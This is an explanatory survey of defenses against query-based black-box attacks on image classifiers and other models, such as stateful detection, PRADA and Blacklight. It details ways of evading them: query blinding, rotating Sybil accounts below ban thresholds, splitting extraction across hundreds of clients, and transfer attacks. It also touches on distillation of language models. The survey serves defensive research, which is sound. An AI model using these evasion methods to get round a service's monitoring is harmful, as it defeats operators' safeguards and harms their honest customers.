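# Account and network metadata in defenses against query-based attacks on machine learning models

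## What the attacker and the service each see when a model is queried

Many companies keep their machine learning models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. A customer opens an account, sends an input such as a photograph or a passage of text, and receives an answer. Each exchange is called a query. The company keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

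In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sends inputs to a model and uses the answers to choose the next inputs, without access to the model's internals. Attackers can open accounts to do this, just as other users can. Some look for an input that the model gets wrong. Others attempt model extraction, training a copy of the model on its answers. Companies and researchers have tried to detect both kinds of attack from the queries a service receives. Some of their defenses rely on who sent a query, while others use only its content. How much the sender's identity helps depends on the attack.

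### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual definition. Let f be the classifier, x an ordinary image, x′ an altered version of it and d a measure of the distance between two images. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) < ε.

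The number ε, the attacker's budget, has to be small enough that the alteration does not change what the picture really shows. A photograph of a dog with faint noise over it still shows a dog, so a new label is a mistake. A common choice for d is the largest change to any single pixel value. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed changes of up to 12.75 on a scale from 0 to 255 in their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label.

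An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how to change every pixel at once so that the model's confidence in the right label falls fastest. An attacker who is a customer of an online service can only send altered images and see how the answers change.

### Searching by query

Suppose the service returns scores, a probability for each label, and rates a photograph 80% "cat" and 15% "dog". Javeri and colleagues describe the attacker's search in terms of the gap between the top score and the runner-up, L(x), which is 0.65 here and reaches zero at the point where the label changes.

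The attacker first needs a direction. They send the photograph x and then m copies of it, each with a tiny random change μuᵢ, where uᵢ is a random direction and μ a small number. From the answers they compute

g = (1/m) Σᵢ [(L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)) / μ] uᵢ.

Each random direction is weighted by how much it changed the gap, so the average g points roughly in the direction that increases the gap fastest. The attacker steps in the opposite direction, to x − ηg, where η sets the step length. If the new image is outside the budget, they replace it with the nearest image inside. They repeat the process from there until the label changes or the queries run out. Each round takes m + 1 queries. Other attacks try one random change at a time instead of estimating a direction, and keep the change only if it narrows the gap.

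A service that returns only the label gives an attacker less information. Nearly every tiny change to a clear picture of a cat leaves the label at "cat", and the attacker has no change in probability to measure. An attacker who sees only labels therefore works close to the decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the label switches, because only there can the attacker learn something from a tiny change. Researchers call these attacks decision-based, and those that use probabilities score-based. Chen and colleagues considered the labels-only setting more realistic. Some commercial services do withhold their scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices.

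Withholding scores protects a model less than it once did. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks, some using scores and others only labels, against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks' average query counts ranged from about 8,800 to 67,400. As late as June 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) said that decision-based attacks need up to tens of thousands of queries, but the best methods now need far fewer. Liu and colleagues allowed each attack at most 1,000 queries per image against an ImageNet classifier that returned only labels. The three most successful methods fooled it on 93.5% to 97.5% of images and averaged 127 to 163 queries per success. Javeri and colleagues report averages of 112 to 546 queries for attacks that used scores against an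 undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under the same cap.

The drop in query counts since 2022 is partly due to differences in measurement. Li and colleagues required a particular wrong label, while the 2026 tests accepted any wrong label. Averaging only over attacks that succeed within a query cap also leaves out the hardest images. But even an approximate fall from thousands of queries to a few hundred matters, because it leaves a defender fewer queries to notice and less time to act.

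### Near-duplicates, and an attack that does not need them

Both steps of the search produce images that look alike. Chen and colleagues explain that each step is small, and that the samples guiding it must lie close to the current image to provide any information about the slope there. Li and colleagues found that consecutive queries in their eight attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

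Defenses that look for this pattern assume that honest queries lie far apart. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) build this assumption into their mathematical model in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The assumption does not always hold. Lee and colleagues give the example of security camera stills, which can resemble each other as closely as attack queries do.

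In model extraction, by contrast, the attacker needs a copy that answers well across the whole range of inputs. The attacker therefore wants answers to varied queries, since a query almost identical to an earlier one adds little to the training data. The queries also have no single original image to cluster around. An exception, noted by Hooda and colleagues, is Jacobian-based augmentation, an older extraction method that makes new queries by slightly altering earlier ones. When the queries are varied, a search for near-duplicates finds little, so the service has to look for other patterns in their content or look at who is sending them.

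### What the service knows about a query

The service receives the input and computes the answer. It also holds query metadata, which is everything it knows about a query apart from its content: the account, the IP address (the network address from which the query came), payment details, the device and the time. An attacker sees the answers and notices if the service refuses a query or closes an account, but sees none of the service's records.

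Metadata has two uses, and a defense can rely on one without the other. The first is linking, or working out which queries belong together. A single query from the search above is an ordinary picture of a cat, and only the series reveals the attack. OpenAI asks developers who build on its models to attach a "safety identifier" to their requests, a stable code for each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this makes it possible to trace activity back to an individual. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes linking on a larger scale, used against distillation, as extraction is usually called when the target is a language model. Anthropic traced three distillation campaigns to particular laboratories through correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The campaigns had used fraudulent accounts and proxy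 services, which hide where traffic comes from. The prompts also helped identify the campaigns because their volume, structure and focus differed from normal use.

The second use of account metadata is in sanctioning. Once a service has decided that a series of queries is an attack, the account that sent them is the obvious target, and the metadata determines how narrowly the service can apply a penalty. If traffic to certain models shows suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the customer's entire organisation if it has not supplied identifiers for its users, or only the user concerned if it has. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists delayed responses as a milder first step.

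Linking queries by account and banning accounts both assume that each party has only one account. An attacker with Sybil accounts, which appear independent but are run by one party, can prevent the service from linking its queries and can continue after a ban. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker controls several accounts and IP addresses and switches to another whenever the service blocks one.

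### The parts of a stateful defense

A stateful defense stores past queries and checks each new one against them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes such defenses as having four parts in addition to the model they protect.

The feature extractor turns each input into a compact description. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat a simpler comparison of raw pixels by rotating or shifting the image a little. Comparing pixels would also require the service to keep full copies of its customers' images. The query store holds the descriptions of past queries. Its capacity is finite, so the service has to clear it periodically, which Li and colleagues envision doing every day or two. The similarity test measures how close a new query is to those in the store. The fourth part is the action. If the new query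 is too close, the service rejects it or bans the account; otherwise, the model answers as usual.

How well the defense works depends on the threshold of its similarity test, which Hooda and colleagues write as τ. The defense catches an altered image when its description lies within τ of the original's, and it wrongly flags a legitimate query when two unrelated images lie within τ of each other. A larger τ makes both more likely. In their experiments, with up to a million images, a higher detection rate always came with a higher false positive rate (the share of legitimate queries wrongly flagged). This trade-off worsened as the attacker spread the samples more widely around the original.

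Wrongly rejecting a query is a small nuisance, but wrongly banning an account can cut a customer off from the service. A ban, however, needs only one detection. Rejection stops an attack only if the defense has high detection coverage, meaning that it flags most of the attack's queries, because the attacker still gets answers to the queries the defense misses.

Feng and colleagues sort four published defenses by these parts. Two of them use hashes, short codes computed from the data.

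| Defense | Query store | Features | Similarity test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful Detection | Per account | Output of a neural network | Distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Ban the account |
| IIoT-SDA (for malware files) | Per account | Output of a neural network | Distance to the 11 nearest earlier queries | Reject the query |
| Blacklight | Global | Hashes of short runs of pixels | Distance to the nearest earlier query | Reject the query |
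| PIHA | Global | Hash that changes little when the image looks the same | Distance to the nearest earlier query | Reject the query |

A defense can use metadata to decide which queries to compare and to decide whom to act against. IIoT-SDA uses the account only for the first, and acts against the query alone. A service could do the reverse, finding near-duplicates across all its traffic and then banning the accounts that sent them.

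### Three kinds of memory

The query store is also the best basis for classifying defenses. A per-account defense, such as Stateful Detection, compares a query only with earlier queries from the same account. It cannot work without metadata, and an attacker can weaken it by spreading a search across many accounts, so that each account's history holds only part of the evidence.

Blacklight and PIHA keep a global store, a single record of past queries from all users. Two near-duplicates match even if they come from different accounts on different continents. However, because each query is compared with everyone's traffic and not just one customer's, innocent queries are more likely to match by coincidence.

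The remaining defenses are stateless, meaning they treat each query separately and store nothing. Javeri and colleagues propose one that keeps the top label but adjusts the other information in the scores, so that the slope an attacker measures points in a misleading direction. It does this for every query from every user, without trying to detect an attack.

Only defenses in the per-account group depend on metadata to link queries. A defense that uses only the content of queries is metadata-free, but it can still store information about past queries. Blacklight, for example, ignores the sender but keeps a fingerprint of every customer's input until the next reset. A service that adopted it to avoid tracking accounts would still keep records derived from its customers' queries.

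### Attacks prepared offline

Some attacks leave no series of queries for the service to detect. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore work on a substitute model whose weights they hold, compute the gradient directly, and send the target only the finished image. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) write in *BlackboxBench* that such transfer attacks "work offline without interacting with the target model". Chen and colleagues accepted that their monitoring could not, by definition, detect transfer attacks, and proposed pairing it with training that makes the model harder to fool.

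This gap is now wide. It looked tolerable in 2022 because transfer attacks did much worse against large models or when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared images on freely available models and tested them on ten leading commercial models that describe pictures in words. An image succeeded if a model's description of it was close in meaning to the model's description of a quite different picture chosen beforehand. With a perturbation budget of 16 on the scale of 255, an average of 77.1% of the images succeeded. Halving the budget reduced the average on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. No account ban or query store could have interrupted the preparation, because none of it passed through the services.

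Attackers can also combine the two approaches by using a substitute model to guide their queries to the service. Zheng and colleagues compared 59 attack methods and found that the best score-based attacks did this and needed far fewer queries as a result. The service still receives queries from such an attack, but fewer near-duplicates.

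## Defenses that judge each account by its own query history

Stateful Detection, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, was the first defense to look for attempts to create adversarial examples in a history of queries instead of in single inputs. It keeps a separate history for each account, and the service closes the account once the detector finds an attack in progress. Attackers can open any number of new accounts, but Chen and colleagues assume that each has "some practical cost", such as a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. They therefore measure security by the number of accounts an attacker loses to detection before an attack succeeds.

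### How Stateful Detection works

When a query arrives, a small neural network called the encoder maps the image to a point in a 256-dimensional space. The detector averages the distances from this point to the 50 nearest earlier points in the same account's history. If the average is below a set threshold, the detector treats the query as part of an attack. The service then clears the history and bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered the detection.

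The encoder decides what counts as near. Chen and colleagues wanted a picture of a dog to keep roughly the same coordinates after someone shifts it slightly or brightens it. They took a network that they had trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and trained it further on pairs of images. Let xᵢ be a training image and xₚ the same image after a random alteration such as a rotation, and let xⱼ and xₙ be two different images. With e for the encoder's output, the contrastive loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

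L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²).

The term ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² is the squared distance between the encodings of two versions of one picture, so reducing it brings them closer together. The other term penalises different pictures only when their encodings are less than m apart. Without this penalty, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same coordinates. Chen and colleagues got the best results with m = √10.

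The choice of 50 neighbours is a compromise. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries more widely, but this gain levelled off at about 50. Using more neighbours also delays the first detection, because the detector cannot judge an account until it has that many earlier queries to compare.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 50 of 50,000, if they all arrived in random order. Because one flag is enough for a ban, a customer who sent those images would lose the account before finishing. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate. A random mix of ten kinds of object is also an easier test than a series of similar stills from a security camera.

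### Results on CIFAR-10

The tests used a classifier that returned only labels. Each attack had to make the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One attack, NES, estimates the gradient from small random changes. Because the classifier returns no scores, NES sends batches of nearby images and counts how often each label comes back. The other, the Boundary attack, starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original in small steps along the decision boundary.

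Both attacks succeeded every time because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection as if from a new account. NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections, and the Boundary attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections, about one detection for every 51 queries in both cases.

No attack can trigger more than that, as Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023) show in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming*. The detector empties its history after each detection and needs k stored queries before it can judge the next one. An attack of Q queries can therefore trigger at most

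D = ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

detections, where the brackets mean rounding down and k is 50 here. The unmodified attacks reached this ceiling. Their account counts therefore mostly reflect how many queries they needed, and an attack that needs few queries loses few accounts, however obvious it is. The ceiling also explains why Li and colleagues measured a detection coverage below 2% for this defense, since one in 51 is 1.96%.

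### Disguised queries

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defense, using query blinding, a method they devised to estimate the model's output for an image without sending that image. The name comes from blind signatures, a cryptographic method for getting a document signed by someone who cannot read it. A blinding function replaces the image x with one or more altered versions, and a revealing function estimates the label of x from the model's outputs for them. Most of the experiments used one altered version, and the attacker took its label as the label of x, since a small change such as darkening an image does not change what it shows. The alteration has to be large enough to separate the query from its neighbours but small enough to preserve the label.

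The researchers tried eight ordinary image alterations, including rotation, cropping, noise and brightness changes. They also trained an auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to produce versions of an image that differ widely in pixels but get the same label. A hybrid attack instead collected labels for widely spaced variations on the image, trained a local substitute model on them and attacked the substitute.

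| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES with the auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary attack with brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 |
| Boundary attack with the auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Hybrid attack, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

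Chen and colleagues treat NES with the auto-encoder as the best attack. Its 13,400 queries could have triggered 262 detections, but the disguise avoided nearly two-thirds of them, leaving an average of 97. That average covers only successful attempts, and the attacker would have lost more accounts in the quarter that failed. The hybrid attack triggered fewer detections per attempt but succeeded only about one time in seven, so the attacker would lose nearly 600 accounts per success.

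When Chen and colleagues replaced the defense's encoder with a plain comparison of pixels, the auto-encoder attack triggered 12 detections instead of 97, and large brightness changes triggered 60 instead of 481. However, they had trained the auto-encoder to defeat pixel comparison, and they suggest that an attacker could train a better one against an imitation of the defense's encoder. So 97 is the fewest detections they found for a reasonably reliable attack, and a more determined attacker might need fewer accounts.

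To make such an imitation, an attacker would have to learn how the encoder works. The service keeps the encoder secret and never shows anyone an image's coordinates, so the attacker can learn only from whether an account is banned. Chen and colleagues estimate that each banned account would reveal about 5.6 bits of information, and that learning enough would take thousands of accounts. Delaying bans would make them less informative, but one version of this gives attackers up to 10% more queries per account, which reduces the number of accounts needed for the best attack from 97 to about 88. Feng and colleagues later built an attack that uses the information revealed by bans and rejections.

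The defense also depends on the service withholding its probability scores. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker who sees the scores can query pairs of images far from the image of interest and extrapolate to estimate that image's scores. This let the score-based version of NES succeed against their detector. The defense also can't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so this attacker would find an error after about 13 ordinary images on average.

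The defense combines the detector with extra training on adversarial examples made for other models. This training cut the success rate of one simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, a serious drawback for a service whose customers are mostly honest.

### The cost of keeping a single account

Chen and colleagues also calculated what it would take to make an adversarial example without losing an account. They made an assumption that favors the attacker, who gets a warning before any query that would trigger a detection. The attacker can then wait until the service has discarded the earlier queries.

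Suppose the service deletes each query after t hours. An attack that would otherwise trigger d detections then takes about d × t hours. With 97 detections and a 100-hour memory, that is 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

If the service instead keeps each account's last N queries, waiting does not help. The attacker has to push the old queries out by sending N unrelated images before each would-be detection, which takes about d × N queries for d such detections. With a memory of 10,000 queries, this comes to 970,000. Google's image recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 images, so the attack would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defense. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* still listed the same price for labelling in September 2025, after a free allowance of 1,000 images a month.

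The service's own costs are tiny by comparison. Each encoded image takes up 512 bytes, so a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute, Google's limit at the time, for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes. Storing that much cost about 14 cents a month.

These figures are too high for newer attacks, because the attacker's delay and expense are proportional to the number of detections, and the design allows at most one detection per 51 queries. The most successful attacks in the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues averaged 127 to 163 queries, enough for three detections at most. Three detections would delay the attacker by 300 hours, or 12.5 days, under the 100-hour memory, or cost about $45 under the 10,000-query memory. The comparison is loose, since those attacks accepted any wrong label and faced a different classifier. But a better encoder or a stricter threshold could not restore the original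 figures, because neither would raise the limit of three detections. The service would have to remember about thirty times as much, which would give honest users' queries more chances to match.

### PRADA and model extraction

Per-account histories appeared even earlier in work on model extraction. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presented a defense that looks for an unnatural pattern in the distances between a client's queries, whether or not the queries are close together. It is based on the idea that the distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researchers expected the distances between an honest client's queries to follow much the same distribution. The extraction attacks known at the time usually began with a few natural pictures and then made more by altering them in steps of a controlled size, which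 produce spikes in the distribution of distances.

For each new query, PRADA looks up which class the model assigned to it and finds the nearest earlier query from the same client in that class. To save memory, it compares the query with a selection of earlier ones, leaving out those that lay very close to others. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest:

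W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are constants derived from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and falls as they depart from it. PRADA raises an alarm when W is below a threshold δ.

With δ set to 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on a model that classifies handwritten digits. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, shortly after the attackers had used up their 100 natural images and switched to artificial ones. It detected a third attack, which began with 5,000 random images, only at query 5,560. Each alarm followed a change in the attacker's behaviour. An attacker with enough natural images never has to make that change, and Juuti and colleagues studied only attackers who lack them.

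A model for German traffic signs was harder to protect. One attack took steps so large that the distances between its queries resembled those between ordinary pictures of signs, and PRADA did not detect it at δ = 0.87. At δ = 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries, but the stricter test caused many false alarms when a simulated client, like a self-driving car, sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

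They also considered how an attacker might respond. Restoring the bell curve would take at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one, and the simple methods they tried for producing the dummies failed. But spreading the queries over enough clients defeats PRADA. Chen and colleagues add that PRADA compares raw pixels, which leaves it open to query blinding.

After an alarm, the service can block the client or start returning the second or third most likely class, which spoils the copy that the attacker is training. Wrong answers do not alert the attacker to change accounts, as a ban would. But they do more harm to an honest client after a false alarm, because the client cannot tell that the answers are wrong.

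### Other uses of an account's history

Stateful Detection also works against some attacks with a different aim, such as adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker gets free computing by making someone else's model do a new job. Zheng and colleagues turned classifiers of everyday objects into classifiers of medical images. They surrounded every picture of a skin lesion or a retina with the same frame of specially chosen pixels and assigned six of the model's labels to each diagnosis, so that "goldfish", for example, stood for one type of lesion. An attacker without the model's weights has to find the right frame by sending many slight variations of it.

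Using 50 neighbours and a 0.1% false positive rate as before, the researchers recorded 779 to 2,266 detections per attack, or 83% to 97% of the possible maximum. Adding even the faintest random noise they tried to the queries cut the accuracy of the reprogrammed models from 78–79% to 18–23%. Preparing the frame on another model and only refining it on the target worked much better. The cheapest such attack took 4,680 queries and triggered 73 detections, which Chen and colleagues calculated would cost a single-account attacker about $1,000. However, the two models had the same training data, an advantage a real attacker might not have.

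These experiments used full-sized ImageNet pictures, whereas Chen and colleagues had tested only on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The encoder caught the attacks even though it was right only about 63% of the time about whether two pictures belonged to the same class. It was trained to treat any two pictures of the same class as similar, so the defense could wrongly flag an honest customer who sends only pictures of dogs. Setting the threshold on a random mix of pictures does not test for that risk.

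Boundary detection is another account-level test, but it does not use similarity. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the test counts how many of an account's queries leave the model almost undecided between two labels, because attackers' queries gather near the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues point out that the test is weak because an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success already.

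For language models, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defense that searches each user's history for harmful tasks spread over many prompts. The defense keeps the prompts that a classifier scored as most harmful, however old they are, and a language model judges the user from this selection. If it kept only the latest prompts, an attacker could push out the revealing ones by sending harmless ones. The gain depended heavily on the judge. Judging the selection instead of each prompt alone raised the detection score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a large open-weight model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task.

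### Why designers chose accounts

One reason to keep a separate history for each customer is speed. Stateful Detection compares each new query with every stored query, so the time per query grows in proportion to the number stored, as Li and colleagues confirmed by measurement. A single customer's history is small enough for this, but a history shared by all customers needs a faster lookup method.

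Keeping a separate history for each account also takes little storage. At 512 bytes per image, a history of 10,000 queries takes about 5 megabytes. PRADA stores whole images and needs 1 to 30 megabytes per client, which Juuti and colleagues consider reasonable for a service with a few hundred clients at a time.

Keeping customers' query histories separate also prevents chance matches between strangers, such as two tourists who upload nearly identical photographs of the same tower. This eases the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described and allows a higher threshold. PRADA's test itself depends on the separation, because it checks whether one client's queries follow a natural pattern, and mixing in thousands of other clients could hide an attacker's spikes.

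This advantage shrinks when an account does not correspond to one person. A developer who builds an app on someone else's model may send thousands of users' queries through one account. Strangers' photographs can then match each other, unless the developer attaches an identifier for each user.

Finally, a service that tracks queries by account can close an attacker's account. This deters the attacker more than rejecting a single query if opening another account takes significant money or effort. Without account closures, a detector that flags at most one query in 51 would do little to deter attacks.

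All of this assumes that opening a new account takes the attacker money or effort. An attacker who is detected 97 times needs 97 credit cards if the service demands a different one for each account, but only has to fill in 97 forms if it asks for just an email address. Feng and colleagues consider Sybil accounts so cheap that they call Stateful Detection trivial to break. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that flushing a 10,000-query memory costs $15 at Google's rate, so an attacker who can open a new account for less than that has no reason to protect the old one. If the new account comes with 1,000 free images, the queries may cost nothing.

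## What happens when the attacker rotates accounts and addresses

An attacker whose account is banned can open another and continue from the same point. The latest version of the image and all the answers so far are on the attacker's computer, and the model gives every customer the same answers. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can easily share partial progress across accounts and IP addresses. This practice, called identity rotation, defeats per-account defenses even when their detectors work as designed.

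### Counting the accounts an attack needs

Suppose an attack needs Q answered queries, and each account receives m answers before the service bans it. The attack then needs about

N = Q / m

accounts, rounded up. A per-account defense can increase N by banning sooner, which lowers m, or by forcing the attacker to use less efficient queries, which raises Q. It can stop the attack only if the attacker runs out of accounts.

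Li and colleagues give the example of a successful attack that took 328 queries against a model protected by Stateful Detection. The attacker used seven accounts. The first six each received 50 answers and lost access at the 51st query, which was as early as the detector's design allowed. The seventh received the last 22 answers. The defense rejected only 6 of the 328 queries, so its detection coverage was 1.8%.

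The same happened with eight attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier in which the attacker switched accounts after every ban. Stateful Detection took 52 to 54 queries on average to detect an attacker, and PRADA took 111 to 115. The attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, and neither defense changed any attack's success rate.

Chen and colleagues aimed only to make each successful attack expensive. Li and colleagues want to prevent every attack from finishing, and a defense that lets through 322 of 328 queries does not meet that goal.

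An attacker can also leave each account before the service bans it. Li and colleagues call this strategy "proactive" and switching after a ban "reactive". The attacker first uses a few accounts to estimate the limit. If bans come at about 50 queries, the attacker might send only 30 from each account. The 322 answers in the example would take 11 accounts instead of 7, but the service would never flag a query. An attacker who knew that Stateful Detection cannot check an account until it has stored 50 of its queries could send all 50 from each account and would need only 7 accounts.

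An attacker who stays below the limit triggers no alarm for the service to investigate and leaves no banned accounts to examine for common features. The accounts also stay open, so if the service deletes stored queries after 100 hours, as in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attacker can use them for another attack about four days later. Chen and colleagues measured the number of accounts by counting detections. This works only if the attacker waits to be banned before switching accounts, because a proactive attacker would trigger no detections.

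The same calculation applies to IP addresses. The attacker has to rotate whichever identifier the service uses to group queries. If the service keeps a history for each address, the attacker has to rotate addresses, and if it treats all accounts at one address as a single customer, the attacker has to rotate both accounts and addresses.

### From 97 accounts to between 2 and 21

In 2019, the best attack that Chen and colleagues found against Stateful Detection required 97 accounts. Four years later, Feng and colleagues attacked the same defense, also on CIFAR-10, with six standard methods and without disguising the queries. They first tested whether the service was comparing queries across accounts, which took about 50 queries and one additional account. The figures below include these. Square succeeded on 98% of images, and the other five methods succeeded on all of them.

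| Attack | Model returns | Attacker's goal | Average queries | Average accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 680 | 14 |
| NES | Scores | A chosen label | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | Label only | A chosen label | 948 | 19 |
| HSJA | Label only | A chosen label | 1,063 | 21 |

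These attackers made no attempt to avoid detection and lost an account about every 50 queries, as the formula predicts. The disguised attack of 2019 got about 138 queries out of each account, but it needed 13,400 of them.

Much of the drop from 97 comes from easier conditions. NES needed far fewer queries when it had scores. In both studies it had to produce a chosen label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. It took 325,200 queries in the 2019 study, without scores or disguise, and 861 in the other study, with scores. The Boundary attack had only labels in both studies, but its average fell from 14,720 queries to 680. Its task had changed. Chen and colleagues required a chosen label and limited the change to each pixel, while Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label and limited the overall change to the image.

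HSJA and QEBA allow the fairest comparison with the 2019 figure of 97 accounts, because both had to produce a chosen label without access to scores. HSJA improves on the Boundary attack by estimating the slope at the decision boundary, and QEBA does the same with fewer directions to search. They needed 21 and 19 accounts, although they too worked under a limit on the overall change. More efficient search therefore probably explains a roughly fivefold drop. The attacks that needed only two or three accounts also had an easier goal.

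Feng and colleagues use the low figures to dispute the common argument that per-account defenses would work if accounts were hard to get. An attacker who needs only three accounts can afford to pay a good deal for each. The argument for per-account defenses is stronger when an attack needs more queries. Hooda and colleagues mention that SEAT, a model extraction defense that looks for similar queries, forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

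### Splitting an attack into parts too small to test

A per-account defense that relies on a statistical test needs enough queries to distinguish a pattern from chance, so it cannot ban an account after the first few. PRADA, for example, tests whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a bell curve. Six distances are too few for this test, because even six values drawn from a bell curve may not resemble one. PRADA therefore runs the test only once it has more than 100 distances.

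Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, show formally how an attacker can exploit this waiting period. They criticise what they call the single client assumption, the idea that an attack comes from one identity. Let A be the set of queries an attack needs and Aᵢ the part sent by client i. A per-client defense computes some measure M from each client's queries and raises an alarm when

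M(Aᵢ) > τ.

An attacker with N clients divides the set into separate parts,

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_N, with |Aᵢ| < n for every i,

where |Aᵢ| is the number of queries in a part and n is the smallest number the test can work with. Since no client reaches n, the defense never applies its test to the attack. This is the proactive strategy in general form, with m equal to n − 1. It makes no difference how accurate M would be with more data. The argument does not cover defenses that compare queries from different clients.

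Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with CerberusAI, a program they wrote to simulate attacks from many clients at once. The target was a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.4% accurate, and the attacker had 2,500 queries to train a copy. They set PRADA to begin testing a client after 50 queries. The table gives PRADA's detection coverage and its precision, the share of flagged queries that belonged to the attack. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

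| Set-up | Precision | Detection coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, judged alone | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, each judged alone | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, judged together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Judged together, with 99% harmless traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Each of the 400 clients sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never tested any of them. The attacker could have avoided testing with only 52 clients sending 49 queries each. PRADA's original design waits longer before testing a client, so about 25 clients would have been enough against it.

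Pooling all the queries made the attack detectable again, with better results than for a single client, until the attacker mixed in harmless queries. In the last row of the table, PRADA flagged nearly every attack query, but its F1 score collapsed because its precision was only 1%. Attack queries also made up 1% of the traffic, so a detector that flagged every query would have done as well. PRADA detected that the traffic as a whole was abnormal but could not identify which queries were responsible, and a service that acted on its alarms would have blocked its honest customers.

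Hiding 2,500 queries in this way takes about 250,000 queries in all, which the attacker would have to send and perhaps pay for. On a busy service, though, other customers already send much of the harmless traffic. Li and colleagues likewise expect PRADA to lose accuracy when it pools customers, because each new query barely changes the overall distribution. They also found pooling very slow. With a million small images in the store, Stateful Detection added about 240 times the model's normal response time to each query, and PRADA added about 68 times.

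Schwarzer and colleagues tested one attack on one simple model, with PRADA as the only defense. They say QUEEN and Model-Guardian, two defenses from 2025, share PRADA's weakness, but they did not test them. The failure against 400 clients needs little further testing, because an attacker can evade any defense that waits for a minimum number of queries from each client by using enough clients to keep each one below the minimum. The failure of pooling is specific to defenses that test the overall distribution of queries. A defense that looks for a close match to an individual earlier query would still find that match among thousands of unrelated queries.

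### Judging each account on less evidence

A defender could respond to rotation by comparing each query with fewer nearest neighbours. If Stateful Detection used 10 instead of 50, it could ban an account at the 11th query, and SurFree's 146 queries would take about 15 accounts instead of 3. Feng and colleagues argue, from Chen and colleagues' own analysis, that this would drastically increase the false positive rate. For example, a shop that had uploaded a dozen photographs of the same shoe could be banned when it uploaded another, because the new photograph would have 10 close neighbours, though not 50.

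The service could compensate by reacting only to closer matches. But Chen and colleagues found that the distance threshold would have to fall steeply with fewer than 50 neighbours. An attacker could then avoid detection by spreading queries only a little more widely.

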